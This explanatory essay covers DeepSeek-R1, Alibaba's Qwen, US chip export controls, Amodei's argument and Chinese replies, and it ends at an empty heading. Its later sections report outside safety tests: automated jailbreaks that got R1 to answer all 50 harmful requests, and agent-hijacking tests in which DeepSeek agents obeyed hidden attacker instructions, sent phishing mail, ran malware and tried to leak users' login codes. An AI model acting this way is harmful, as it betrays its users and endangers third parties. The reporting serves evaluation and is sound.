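# The debate over Chinese open-weight AI models after DeepSeek-R1

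## What DeepSeek and Alibaba released, and why they released it openly

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China, that grew out of a hedge fund called High-Flyer. On January 20, 2025, it released R1, a language model that came close to the best American models in mathematics and programming, and let anyone download the model for free. The release started a long argument in the United States and China, much of it about American export controls, which have restricted the sale of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022. People also argued about which country was ahead and whether Chinese models were safe to build on.

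R1 is an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download, run and alter its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model writes. A model can be open-weight even if its developer does not publish the training data and code. DeepSeek did not publish R1's training data, so some people refuse to call it "open source". R1 is also a reasoning model, meaning that DeepSeek used reinforcement learning, a kind of automated trial and error, to train it to write out its reasoning step by step before it answers.

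### From V3 to R1

DeepSeek built R1 from V3, a more ordinary language model it had released on December 26, 2024. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). This design, called a mixture of experts, saves a great deal of computation by routing each token through only a few specialised sub-networks. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, according to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

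The company then took the base version of V3, which could do little more than continue a text, and trained it on problems whose answers a program can check. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the method. The model writes sixteen answers to each problem. An answer earns a reward if its final result is correct or its code passes the tests, and a further reward if it lays out the reasoning in the required format. The training program then subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If four of the sixteen answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each right answer therefore scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, and training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. A problem that the model always or never solves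 has no effect on training, because every answer's reward equals the average.

No one showed the model how to reason during this stage, but its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers also grew longer, and it checked its own work more often.

DeepSeek called the result R1-Zero. Its output was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English in one chain of reasoning. To turn it into R1, the company added a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, a reward for keeping to one language, about 800,000 more training examples, and a last round of reinforcement learning in which other models scored the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. R1 reached 79.8% on the AIME, against 79.2% for o1, the OpenAI reasoning model DeepSeek compared it with. It trailed o1 on graduate-level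 science questions (71.5% to 75.7%) and by a wide margin on short factual ones (30.1% to 47.0%). The description "close to the best American models" was therefore fair for mathematics and code but overstated R1's general knowledge.

DeepSeek also used the 800,000 examples, most of them written by an earlier stage of R1, to train six smaller models built on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. Training one model on another's outputs is known as distillation. Media reports in January 2025 suggested that researchers at OpenAI thought DeepSeek had trained R1 this way on OpenAI's outputs. DeepSeek denied to the paper's referees that R1 had learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, but conceded that V3's training data, gathered from the web, included many answers written by OpenAI's models. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that one referee,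 Lewis Tunstall of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, said he could not be completely sure, but that other laboratories' attempts to repeat the work suggested the training method did not need OpenAI's outputs.

### The stated costs and the chips behind them

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. When the first US export controls arrived in October 2022, Nvidia's leading AI chip was the H100. Those rules restricted a chip only if it combined high computing power with fast links to other chips, so for the Chinese market Nvidia made the H800, an H100 with its links slowed by more than half. Much of the engineering in V3 went into hiding delays in communication between chips, the H800's weak point. In October 2023 the US government rewrote the rules to focus on computing power, which barred the H800. Nvidia then designed the H20, which computes far more slowly than an H100 but has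 more and faster memory, so it suits running a finished model better than training a new one.

V3's full training took 2.788 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Headlines rounded this to "$6 million". DeepSeek said in its V3 report that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data. Because it counts only assumed rent, it also excludes salaries and the price of buying the chips. DeepSeek later gave a figure of $294,000 for R1, or 147,000 chip-hours at the same rate. This covers only the training stage added on top of V3 and omits preparatory runs on a smaller model with older chips. Neither figure represents what it would cost a newcomer to produce R1 from scratch.

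The reported chip-hours look credible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard formulas for training compute to a model of V3's size and arrives at about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to DeepSeek's figure. V3 was cheap to train, but it used about as much computation as expected for its size.

Investors were less calm, and on Monday, January 27, 2025, Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%. Channels TV's *Nvidia Loses Nearly $600bn In Value As Chinese AI Firm Jolts Shares* (2025) put the loss at some $589 billion, and NBC DFW called it the biggest drop ever for a US company. Dell, Oracle and Super Micro Computer, whose data-centre businesses rely on Nvidia's chips, each lost at least 8.7%. The Dow Jones index, which has fewer technology companies in it, finished the day higher, so the sell-off was a judgment on AI spending in particular. The timing is a little odd,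 because V3's cost had been public for a month and R1's would stay unpublished until September. The news in January was that a company most investors had never heard of had released a model that matched o1 in mathematics. Within days Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, argued that none of this weakened the case for export controls.

### Qwen and the spread of Chinese models

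Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing company, had been releasing models for longer than DeepSeek. It released its first Qwen model in April 2023 and the third generation, Qwen3, on April 29, 2025. According to *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek concentrates on one large flagship model, while Alibaba can afford to develop models of many sizes. Qwen3 models range from 0.6 billion to 235 billion weights. The smallest can run on a phone, while R1 needs a rack of expensive machines.

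R1 got the attention, with 10.9 million downloads from Hugging Face by September 2025, but Qwen accounts for most downloads of Chinese models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of all downloads on the site in the year to August 2025, passing the American share (15.8%) for the first time. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked a narrower set of about 1,500 language models and found a much wider gap, with 1.15 billion cumulative downloads for Chinese models by March 2026 against 723 million for American ones. Qwen alone had 942 million, about twice as many as Llama, which it had overtaken only in September 2025.

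In the newest figures, from August 2026, Hugging Face counted about 2.045 billion Qwen downloads so far that year, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's. Alibaba also announced a total of 3 billion, but reports conflict on what it covers. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) gives it as the total for the past six months. *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (CCPIT, 2026), from a Chinese trade promotion body, gives it as the cumulative total across all platforms, which fits the earlier counts much better.

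Download totals are an imprecise measure of how much a model is used. Hugging Face counts every request for a model file, including those from automated software tests that fetch the same small model repeatedly. A company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers adds only one download. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had about as many downloads as six rival organisations combined, including OpenAI and Nvidia.

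But other measures also show Chinese open models ahead. OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on to many different models, records how much text each one processes. Lambert and Brand found that the Chinese share of open-model use there rose from 2.8% to over 70% in fourteen months, with DeepSeek ahead of Qwen. Developers who publish altered versions of open models also mostly start from Qwen. Constellation Research quotes a Hugging Face count of 151,448 Qwen derivatives, 2.6 times as many as for all of Meta's models. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that Chinese models make up 60.5% of open-weight use among scientific papers that rely on a single family of models. The exact size of the lead is uncertain, but it seems to me hard to dispute that there is one.

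### What open weights allow and rule out

DeepSeek's own app sends users' questions to a company in China, but people who download R1 and run it on their own machines don't have to send their data to anyone. This is a large part of the appeal for businesses with confidential data and for governments, which can adapt a model to local data under their own laws, as Hugging Face (2026) pointed out in a review of the field. V3's original licence limited redistribution and large-scale commercial use, whereas R1 and Qwen3 came with standard permissive licences that allow almost any use.

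The same freedom removes the developer's control. DeepSeek cannot recall R1 or repair copies that people have already downloaded. It published an improved version in May 2025, but the January copies went on working as before. It also cannot stop anyone from retraining the model. DeepSeek acknowledged in the R1 paper that further training of a public model could undo its built-in protections.

Those protections come in two layers. Model-level safeguards are refusals that the developer trains into the weights, so every copy has them until someone trains them out. System-level safeguards are filters that a company runs on its own service to check what goes into the model and what comes out. A download does not include these filters, so whoever runs the copy has to supply their own or do without.

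This matters because of two kinds of attack, jailbreaks and agent hijacking. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse, such as one for instructions to make explosives. Agent hijacking targets AI agents, which are programs that use a model to act for a user, for example by reading email or running code. The attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, and the agent follows them instead of doing the user's task. Testers measure both by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests or hijacking attempts that succeed, and R1 did badly on both in outside tests.

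### Why they gave the weights away

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek and the hedge fund High-Flyer, told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr in July 2024, half a year before R1, that secrecy gives only a temporary lead when a technology moves this fast. OpenAI's secrecy, he argued, had not stopped others from catching up. He believed a company's lasting advantage is its team and what the team has learned. He also thought that publishing earns respect and attracts talented people, and he described it as more a matter of culture than of business. High-Flyer was funding DeepSeek, which must have made that view easier to hold. But researchers at other Chinese laboratories give similar reasons, and Meinhardt and colleagues list credibility in the global AI community among them.

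Alibaba's motive is more familiar. It is China's leading cloud provider, and customers who build on Qwen may well rent Alibaba's computers to run it. Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen3 as the base for its main language model, which could help Alibaba win cloud business across Southeast Asia. It remains uncertain whether free models bring Alibaba or its Western competitors enough paying customers.

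DeepSeek has no cloud business for its open models to support. It works with clients who run its models on other companies' machines. The chip shortage may have been another reason to release the models openly, since a company without enough hardware to serve users worldwide can let them run its models on their own machines. Liang did not give this reason; it is an inference from DeepSeek's position.

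The Chinese government has promoted open-source AI since its 2017 national AI plan, and in its diplomacy it contrasts Chinese openness with American export controls and closed models. But the evidence suggests that R1 was not government policy. Meinhardt and colleagues found that DeepSeek succeeded with little or no direct state support, and Premier Li Qiang invited Liang to a government symposium only after V3 had made the company known. State support did more to create favourable conditions, by training engineers and helping to build computing infrastructure, than to make any one company publish its weights.

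After January 2025, competition also pushed Chinese companies to release models openly. Baidu, whose chief executive had been one of China's most outspoken defenders of closed models, released its Ernie 4.5 models openly in June. Its releases on Hugging Face rose from none in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025.

### The American answer

In July 2025 the White House published America's AI Action Plan, which treated open models as a strategic asset. The White House reasoned that the models businesses and researchers everywhere build on could become world standards, and that these should be American. The plan let each developer decide whether to release weights and offered mostly indirect help, such as better access to computing power for start-ups and universities. It also directed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body within the standards agency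 NIST, to evaluate Chinese models. CAISI was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported, among the first results, that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025.

OpenAI followed on August 5 with gpt-oss, two reasoning models under a permissive licence. They were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Shortly after R1 appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written on Reddit that the company had been on the wrong side of history about open models.

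gpt-oss had a mixed reception. On Chatbot Arena, where users compare models' answers without knowing which model wrote them, 22 releases from five Chinese laboratories ranked above the larger gpt-oss model in December 2025. Yet Lambert and Brand found that the same model had roughly 17 to 20 times the downloads they would expect of a large model, while DeepSeek's V3.2 had far fewer than expected. gpt-oss appears in only 0.7% of the scientific papers that *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* covers. Meta and Nvidia released new open models in the summer of 2026. By then, developers were publishing roughly 200 new derivatives of Qwen every day.

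## Dario Amodei's case for export controls and the Chinese replies

About a week after R1 came out, Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the release made American limits on chip sales more important than before. He runs Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with DeepSeek's, so keeping chips away from Chinese companies also helps his own. He had already called for tighter controls a few weeks before R1 came out, which is some evidence that he didn't make up the argument to explain away a rival. One of the essay's key numbers, the cost of training Claude, comes from Anthropic, and outsiders can't check it.

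### Why cheaper training need not mean fewer chips

The investors who sold Nvidia's shares seem to have reasoned that if a good model costs $6 million, AI companies will need fewer chips. Amodei begins his answer with scaling laws, the finding that models get steadily better at a wide range of tasks as developers spend more on training them. In his invented example, a $1 million model might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%, so each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 percentage points.

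Engineers also keep finding ways to get the same result with less computation. If one of these doubles efficiency, the 40% model costs $5 million instead of $10 million. Amodei says companies typically spend as much as before, or more, to get a better model rather than keep the saving, because more intelligent systems are so valuable to them. On his illustrative numbers, a company that kept spending $100 million would move from 60% to about 66%. Efficiency therefore makes each chip more valuable and most benefits whoever has the most chips, but only as long as someone will pay for smarter models.

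The last factor in Amodei's argument is the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1. In early 2025 this stage was new and companies spent little on it, so raising spending from $0.1 million to $1 million brought large gains. Several companies could make a good reasoning model if they started from a strong ordinary model. Amodei expected that to end once the leaders were spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on the new stage. He thought V3 was the real achievement and that R1 mostly repeated what OpenAI had done with o1. In the *LessWrong* discussion of *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, one commenter found it strange that Amodei never mentioned R1-Zero, the version that learned to reason without worked examples.

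### Was V3 cheaper than the trend?

Amodei accepted DeepSeek's figure of about $6 million for V3's final training run but rejected the comparison with the billions that American companies had supposedly spent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he considered the better model, had cost "a few $10M's" to train nine to twelve months before he wrote the essay.

He then estimated what V3 should have cost if it had followed the usual trend. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls about fourfold a year, and that V3 was weaker than the best American models by about a factor of two in training cost. Together, these guesses imply that a model like V3 should cost about an eighth as much as an American model from a year earlier. Eight times V3's $6 million is $48 million. If Sonnet cost less than that, as "a few $10M's" probably implies, V3 was no cheaper than the trend predicted. He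 therefore concluded that DeepSeek was "on-trend at best".

Both inputs are guesses, and the verdict is sensitive to them:

| Assumptions | V3 should be cheaper by | Sonnet's cost if V3 is exactly on trend |
|---|---|---|
| Costs fall 4x a year, V3 is 2x weaker, models one year apart | 8x | $48 million |
| The same, but models nine months apart | 5.7x | $34 million |
| Costs fall 4x a year, V3 is equally good, one year apart | 4x | $24 million |
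| Costs fall 1.68x a year, V3 is 2x weaker, one year apart | 3.4x | $20 million |

The 1.68 in the last row comes from a 2020 paper by Amodei's team. It leaves out hardware improvements, and he thought progress had sped up since. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), by Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, gives the fourfold guess some outside support. It reports that better algorithms halve the computation needed about every eight months and that better hardware doubles performance per dollar every two years. Combined, these rates give almost exactly a fourfold improvement per year. The factor of two for V3's weakness rests on Amodei's judgment alone.

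If Sonnet cost $30 million, five times as much as V3, then V3 was behind the trend in the first two rows and a little ahead of it in the last two. V3 is not far from the trend under any of these assumptions, so Amodei's main point that it did not overturn the economics of AI still holds. His suggestion that DeepSeek probably fell short of the trend is much weaker. He also never explained what his figure includes, while DeepSeek's covers only the assumed cost of renting chips for the final training run.

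Amodei wrote that DeepSeek had nearly matched American models seven to ten months older for "a good deal less cost". He did find it new that a Chinese company had been the first to show the expected saving.

### Fifty thousand chips and two possible worlds

The cost of one training run also doesn't show how many chips a company owns. Amodei cited reports, which he couldn't confirm, that DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a mix of H100s, H800s and H20s worth about $1 billion. He guessed that the big American companies had only two or three times as many. In a footnote, he corrected his statement in earlier interviews that DeepSeek's chips were all H100s.

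The mix mattered because the H100, unlike the other two, had never been legal to export to China. Any H100s DeepSeek had must have been smuggled, though Nvidia said DeepSeek had complied with the controls. Amodei took the mix as a sign that the controls were working, since otherwise DeepSeek would have had only H100s. But he also wrote that DeepSeek was not much more limited in resources than its American competitors. If so, the controls had so far affected DeepSeek's choice of chips more than its ability to develop AI.

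Amodei defended the controls mainly for what they might do later. He thought AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026-2027. He argued that smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade, but that $10 billion would be hard to hide and $100 billion harder still. At $20,000 a chip, a price calculated from his figures, a million chips would cost $20 billion.

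If China got millions of chips despite the controls, Amodei wrote, both it and the United States would have powerful AI, which he called a bipolar world. He didn't expect that balance to last, because China could put more of its talent and money into military uses and already has a larger industrial base. If China failed to get the chips, the world would be unipolar, at least for a time, with only the United States and its allies having powerful AI. He thought it possible that they would keep the lead for good, since AI can help to build better AI. He also wrote that China should share in the medical and scientific benefits, and that the aim was to stop it gaining military dominance.

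A commenter in the same LessWrong discussion raised the good objection that China could steal the first such models, since by default nobody would be protecting them well enough. The commenter then partly defended Amodei's case by noting that a thief would still need a great many chips to run the stolen model at scale.

Amodei had also spent years warning about an AI race, and ChinaTalk, a publication about Chinese technology and policy, asked him how that fitted with export controls. He answered that the two weren't really opposed, because he was worried about a race between equally matched countries. This assumes that China is racing for the same thing, which Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, disputed before a House committee in April 2026. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* (Chan, 2026), he said that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for artificial general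 intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever people can, and that they care more about putting AI to use.

### The engineer's reply and Ding's warning

Chinese engineers and investors discussed the essay at length on WeChat, the country's main messaging app. Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible* translates some of their comments. Many thought Amodei was partly right but small-minded. "Blowing out someone else's candle won't make yours shine any brighter," one wrote. Another complained that American AI leaders had given up on the ideal of advancing AI and were picking political sides.

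In the longest reply, an engineer whom Geopolitechs does not name conceded a lot to Amodei. He thought any team with enough money and engineering skill could have reached R1's level in 2024 or 2025, and that DeepSeek happened to get there first. He credited DeepSeek with superb engineering but no fundamental discovery, which is close to Amodei's account of V3. He also granted that controls make good chips harder to get and may delay some breakthroughs.

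He denied that delay would decide the outcome. In his view, AI resembles energy, semiconductors and cloud computing, industries in which many countries end up building the same infrastructure. He expected money, supply chains and Chinese hardware to overcome any barrier. The United States would not monopolise AI, and China, Europe, Japan and India would not stay shut out. Semiconductors fit his argument poorly, because a few companies in a few countries still dominate the making of advanced chips, which is why the controls have an effect.

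The two men are partly answering different questions. Amodei needs the controls to hold only for a few years around the arrival of very powerful AI, after which the lead might sustain itself. The engineer mentions this idea but replies only that AI will go on spreading whoever is ahead. If AI keeps improving at roughly its present pace, the engineer is probably right that a two-year delay matters little. If AI starts to speed up its own development sharply, the same delay could matter more than anything else in the dispute. Neither man offers evidence on whether that will happen.

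On January 21, 2025, a few days before Amodei's essay, Chinese vice premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in Davos that unchecked international competition in AI was a "gray rhino", a likely danger that people neglect. Ding, who was in charge of science and technology, promised that China would not compete recklessly and compared safety to a car's brakes, without which no driver dares to accelerate. He wanted the United Nations at the centre of AI governance and didn't want AI to become a game for rich countries.

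Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) found that no top Chinese official had applied "gray rhino" and "disorderly competition" to the international AI race before the speech. In finance, government action tended to follow when officials called something a gray rhino. Concordia AI also noted that the speech fitted China's usual criticism of American export controls, and a country with fewer chips has an obvious reason to ask for a calmer race. The warning could still be sincere, just as Amodei could be right despite Anthropic's interests.

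### Did the controls backfire?

Americans also disagreed about the controls. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that they may be speeding up China's progress. American companies with plenty of chips feel little pressure to use them well, while DeepSeek's engineers had to find efficient methods because they couldn't simply add more hardware. Once China can make its own advanced chips, the commentary argued, it will have both the hardware and the better methods. The commentary said this argument holds only if DeepSeek's cost claims are true. It also named two older weaknesses in the controls, a black market in chips and Chinese companies' ability to rent computers abroad. It disclosed that Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft fund Brookings.

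Lin and Heim replied to this argument a week later. They wrote that if scarcity produced better AI, start-ups with few chips would lead the field, but the leaders are companies that have spent more than $500 million on chips. A shortage may well push engineers towards efficiency, but it also limits how many experiments they can run. Liang Wenfeng himself named the chip embargo as DeepSeek's main constraint.

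RAND attributed DeepSeek's success to gaps in the controls. DeepSeek had bought 10,000 older A100 chips before any controls existed. The Commerce Department realised within a month that allowing H800 sales was a mistake, but took most of a year to ban them. The H20 has 6.7 times less computing power than the H800, so training V3 on the same number of H20s would have taken about a year instead of eight weeks, if computing power were the only limit. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC also made at least hundreds of thousands of restricted chip dies, the circuits at the heart of AI chips, for the Chinese company Huawei.

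Brookings is probably right about where DeepSeek's engineers put their effort, since much of V3's design works around the H800's slow links. But that shows only that scarcity changed what they worked on. Showing that the controls helped China overall would require knowing what the same engineers would have built without them, and Liang evidently thought he would have done better with more chips.

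### The distillation charge

Part of R1's success might have come from distilling OpenAI's models, as OpenAI alleged, rather than from chips or ingenuity. Amodei took no position on the accusation and accepted DeepSeek's account for the sake of argument. DeepSeek later denied it, saying among other things that it had not deliberately used OpenAI's outputs in V3's basic training. Stanford CRFM, a research centre that grades AI companies on disclosure, gave DeepSeek no credit for explaining how it acquires data in its *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, partly because the company didn't fully explain where it got the data for the steps from V3 to R1. DeepSeek's denial is most specific about the basic training, but distillation would be just as useful in those later steps.

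The Chinese engineer thought the charge was irrelevant because DeepSeek could have reached R1-Zero's level through reinforcement learning without any of OpenAI's data. Others on WeChat cited a Chinese Academy of Sciences study that they said found heavy distillation in most leading models except Claude and Gemini. An intellectual property lawyer added that training on a model's outputs, without taking its weights or code, is hard to challenge as copying under copyright law. Such training could still breach a company's terms of use.

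By 2026 the accusation had spread well beyond DeepSeek. The House hearing where Chan testified was titled "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". According to reporting by The Information, summarised by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, OpenAI and Anthropic began policing distillation much more aggressively in September 2026. Chinese researchers believe that the newest American models put a statistical fingerprint in their text and give worse answers to suspicious accounts, according to the same reporting. In October, DeepSeek researchers estimated that losing access completely could widen the American lead from between three and six months to about nine months.

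If that estimate is right, distillation had put Chinese developers a few months ahead of where they would otherwise have been in late 2026. It doesn't show what DeepSeek did in 2024, but it weakens the engineer's claim that knowledge spreads whatever anyone does, because some of it was spreading through accounts that American companies could close.

### Where China got its computing power

Amodei wanted the government to ban the H20 and close loopholes quickly. The Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025 but let them resume that summer. According to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Trump agreed after a 2025 summit with Xi Jinping to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a much stronger Hopper chip, and the government began to consider applications case by case in January 2026. The chips travelled through the United States so that the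 government could collect a 25% tariff, as Technopolis News explained in *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warned that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. Actual sales look far smaller. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products in the quarter ending October 25, 2026, or about 120,000 chips at Amodei's implied price. It stopped shipping them in November without giving a reason. Beijing had also been blocking imports to push Chinese companies towards domestic chips.

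Smuggling continued alongside the legal trade. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had long denied it, but he told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (NPR, 2026) reports that Huang learned in 2024 of a US investigation into Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer that denies wrongdoing. Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang maintained Nvidia itself had complied with the controls. His admission makes Amodei's suspicion about smuggled H100s more plausible, but it doesn't show whether smuggling could reach the millions of chips that Amodei thought would be hard to hide.

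Renting chips abroad may have mattered more than either. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (ServerNews, October 2026), a Russian report based on the South China Morning Post, put China's rented foreign capacity at the equivalent of one million H100s that year, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, got most of its Nvidia computing this way and relied on it to train its Kimi K3 model. So China was on course to use millions of chips without importing them, much as Brookings had warned in January 2025, though Amodei's essay doesn't discuss renting.

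In November 2026, BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs the controls, announced a rule restricting remote access to advanced American chips (BIS, 2026). Data centres that use these chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents now need a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Most exports of the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need one. The rule took effect on November 19, and existing data centres have 90 days to obtain a licence. Moonshot has already dropped a planned $150 million deal in Indonesia. Until then the United States had never really tried the tightly enforced controls that Amodei was asking for, so it isn't fair to judge them by how close Chinese models had come to American ones.

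The evidence so far favours Amodei over the engineer on the chips China makes itself. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate the power supply of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, then worked out which chips would fill it. They estimated its capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. The site is among the largest in China but has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, which implies that Colossus 2 has the equivalent of more than a million H100s.

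The gap in production is even wider. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The main shortage is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI, the research group behind both estimates, calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Chinese chips also have buggy, poorly documented software, so Chinese developers still prefer to train on Western chips when they can get them.

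Some Chinese companies may be managing without the restricted chips. Meituan, best known for food delivery, says it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 domestic chips. DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model on April 24, 2026. Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether the company trained it on Huawei's hardware.

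## Outside safety tests, from Cisco's to the US government's

In the week Nvidia's shares fell, security researchers tested whether R1 would refuse dangerous requests and found that a simple automated attack could get it to answer almost any of them.

### Cisco's fifty requests

On January 31, 2025, researchers from the American networking and security company Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania published a test of R1 and five other models. They drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public set of 400 harmful tasks that range from cybercrime and chemical weapons to misinformation and copyright violation. A program searched for a jailbreak for each request, and people helped check the answers. Cisco reported that the program jailbroke R1 on all 50 requests, an attack success rate of 100%, and that the whole assessment cost less than $50.

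The other models did better, though some only slightly. OpenAI's o1-preview gave harmful answers 26% of the time, according to *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts* (Dyos, 2025). SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* reports rates from 36% to 96% for the remaining four, and Futurism attributes the 96% rate to Meta's Llama 3.1. A reader's comment under Cisco's post gives 86% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is within that range.

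The difference between R1's 100% failure rate and Llama's 96% is two requests out of 50, too few to really show that R1 was less safe. The headlines were about DeepSeek, although Llama, an American open-weight model, did almost as badly.

Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods, including reinforcement learning and distillation, might have damaged R1's safety. Its own results fit that idea poorly, because OpenAI also used reinforcement learning to teach o1-preview to reason, and that model had the lowest rate of the six. Llama 3.1, which isn't a reasoning model, had nearly the highest. In a comment on the post, one reader offered the simpler explanation that DeepSeek had put little effort into safety. Cisco sells a product for protecting AI systems, and its post advised businesses to use third-party protection. DeepSeek did not immediately respond when Fortune asked about the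 test.

An attack success rate measures how often a model answers harmful prompts, not how much the answers would help a criminal. Amodei addressed this more serious question in an interview with ChinaTalk's Jordan Schneider. Anthropic tests whether models will produce information about bioweapons that people can't easily find on Google or in textbooks. He said DeepSeek's model did "the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested" and had no blocks at all against giving such information. He didn't think current models were dangerous in this way, but said they might be later that year or the next. He gave no scores and was talking about a competitor, so his remark is weaker evidence than a published test.

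*Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025) found that the safeguards of closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could be removed too.

### What CAISI tested and found

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its own evaluation on September 30, 2025. Its mandate covered the tests of Chinese models that America's AI Action Plan had ordered, as well as the adoption of foreign AI, the state of international competition, security weaknesses and foreign influence. CAISI therefore set out to compare countries as well as models. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) described the result as the first comprehensive government assessment of DeepSeek against leading American models.

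CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1, its May 2025 update (R1-0528) and the newer V3.1. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss and with Anthropic's Opus 4. Some of the 19 benchmarks were public, and others were private ones that CAISI had built with universities and other federal agencies. DeepSeek released V3.2 the same week the evaluation appeared, as Tom's Hardware (2025) pointed out, so the evaluation did not cover DeepSeek's latest model.

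DeepSeek did worst on security. NIST reported that agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three models, were on average 12 times as likely as leading American ones to follow an attacker's hidden instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving up passwords), ran malicious software and passed on users' login details. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that in one of the underlying results, a DeepSeek agent tried to send away users' two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for American models.

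When CAISI used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. R1-0528 was an improved version of the model Cisco had tested, so DeepSeek had evidently not fixed the problem by May.

CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. According to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, the test had 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations. By Ticong's figures, V3.1 gave such answers 12% of the time in Chinese and 5% in English, compared with 2 to 3% for American models. "Four times" is about right for Chinese, but the English rate was only about double the American one.

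CAISI found that GPT-5 mini cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 to reach a similar level of performance across 13 benchmarks, which surprised people who knew DeepSeek for its low prices. CAISI compared the cost of whole tasks, and a model with a low price per token can cost more per task if it needs more tokens or more attempts.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes NIST, said the report showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's own conclusion was milder, that the security weaknesses and censorship "may pose a risk" to developers, consumers and national security. DeepSeek was the only foreign company it had tested, so its results can't support a verdict on foreign AI in general. According to Daily Security Review, the researchers also cautioned that their findings were preliminary and limited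 to the areas they had tested.

Lutnick's version got more attention in Washington than the caveats. Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman, told Axios he hoped the report would win bipartisan support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices.

### Hartford's objections

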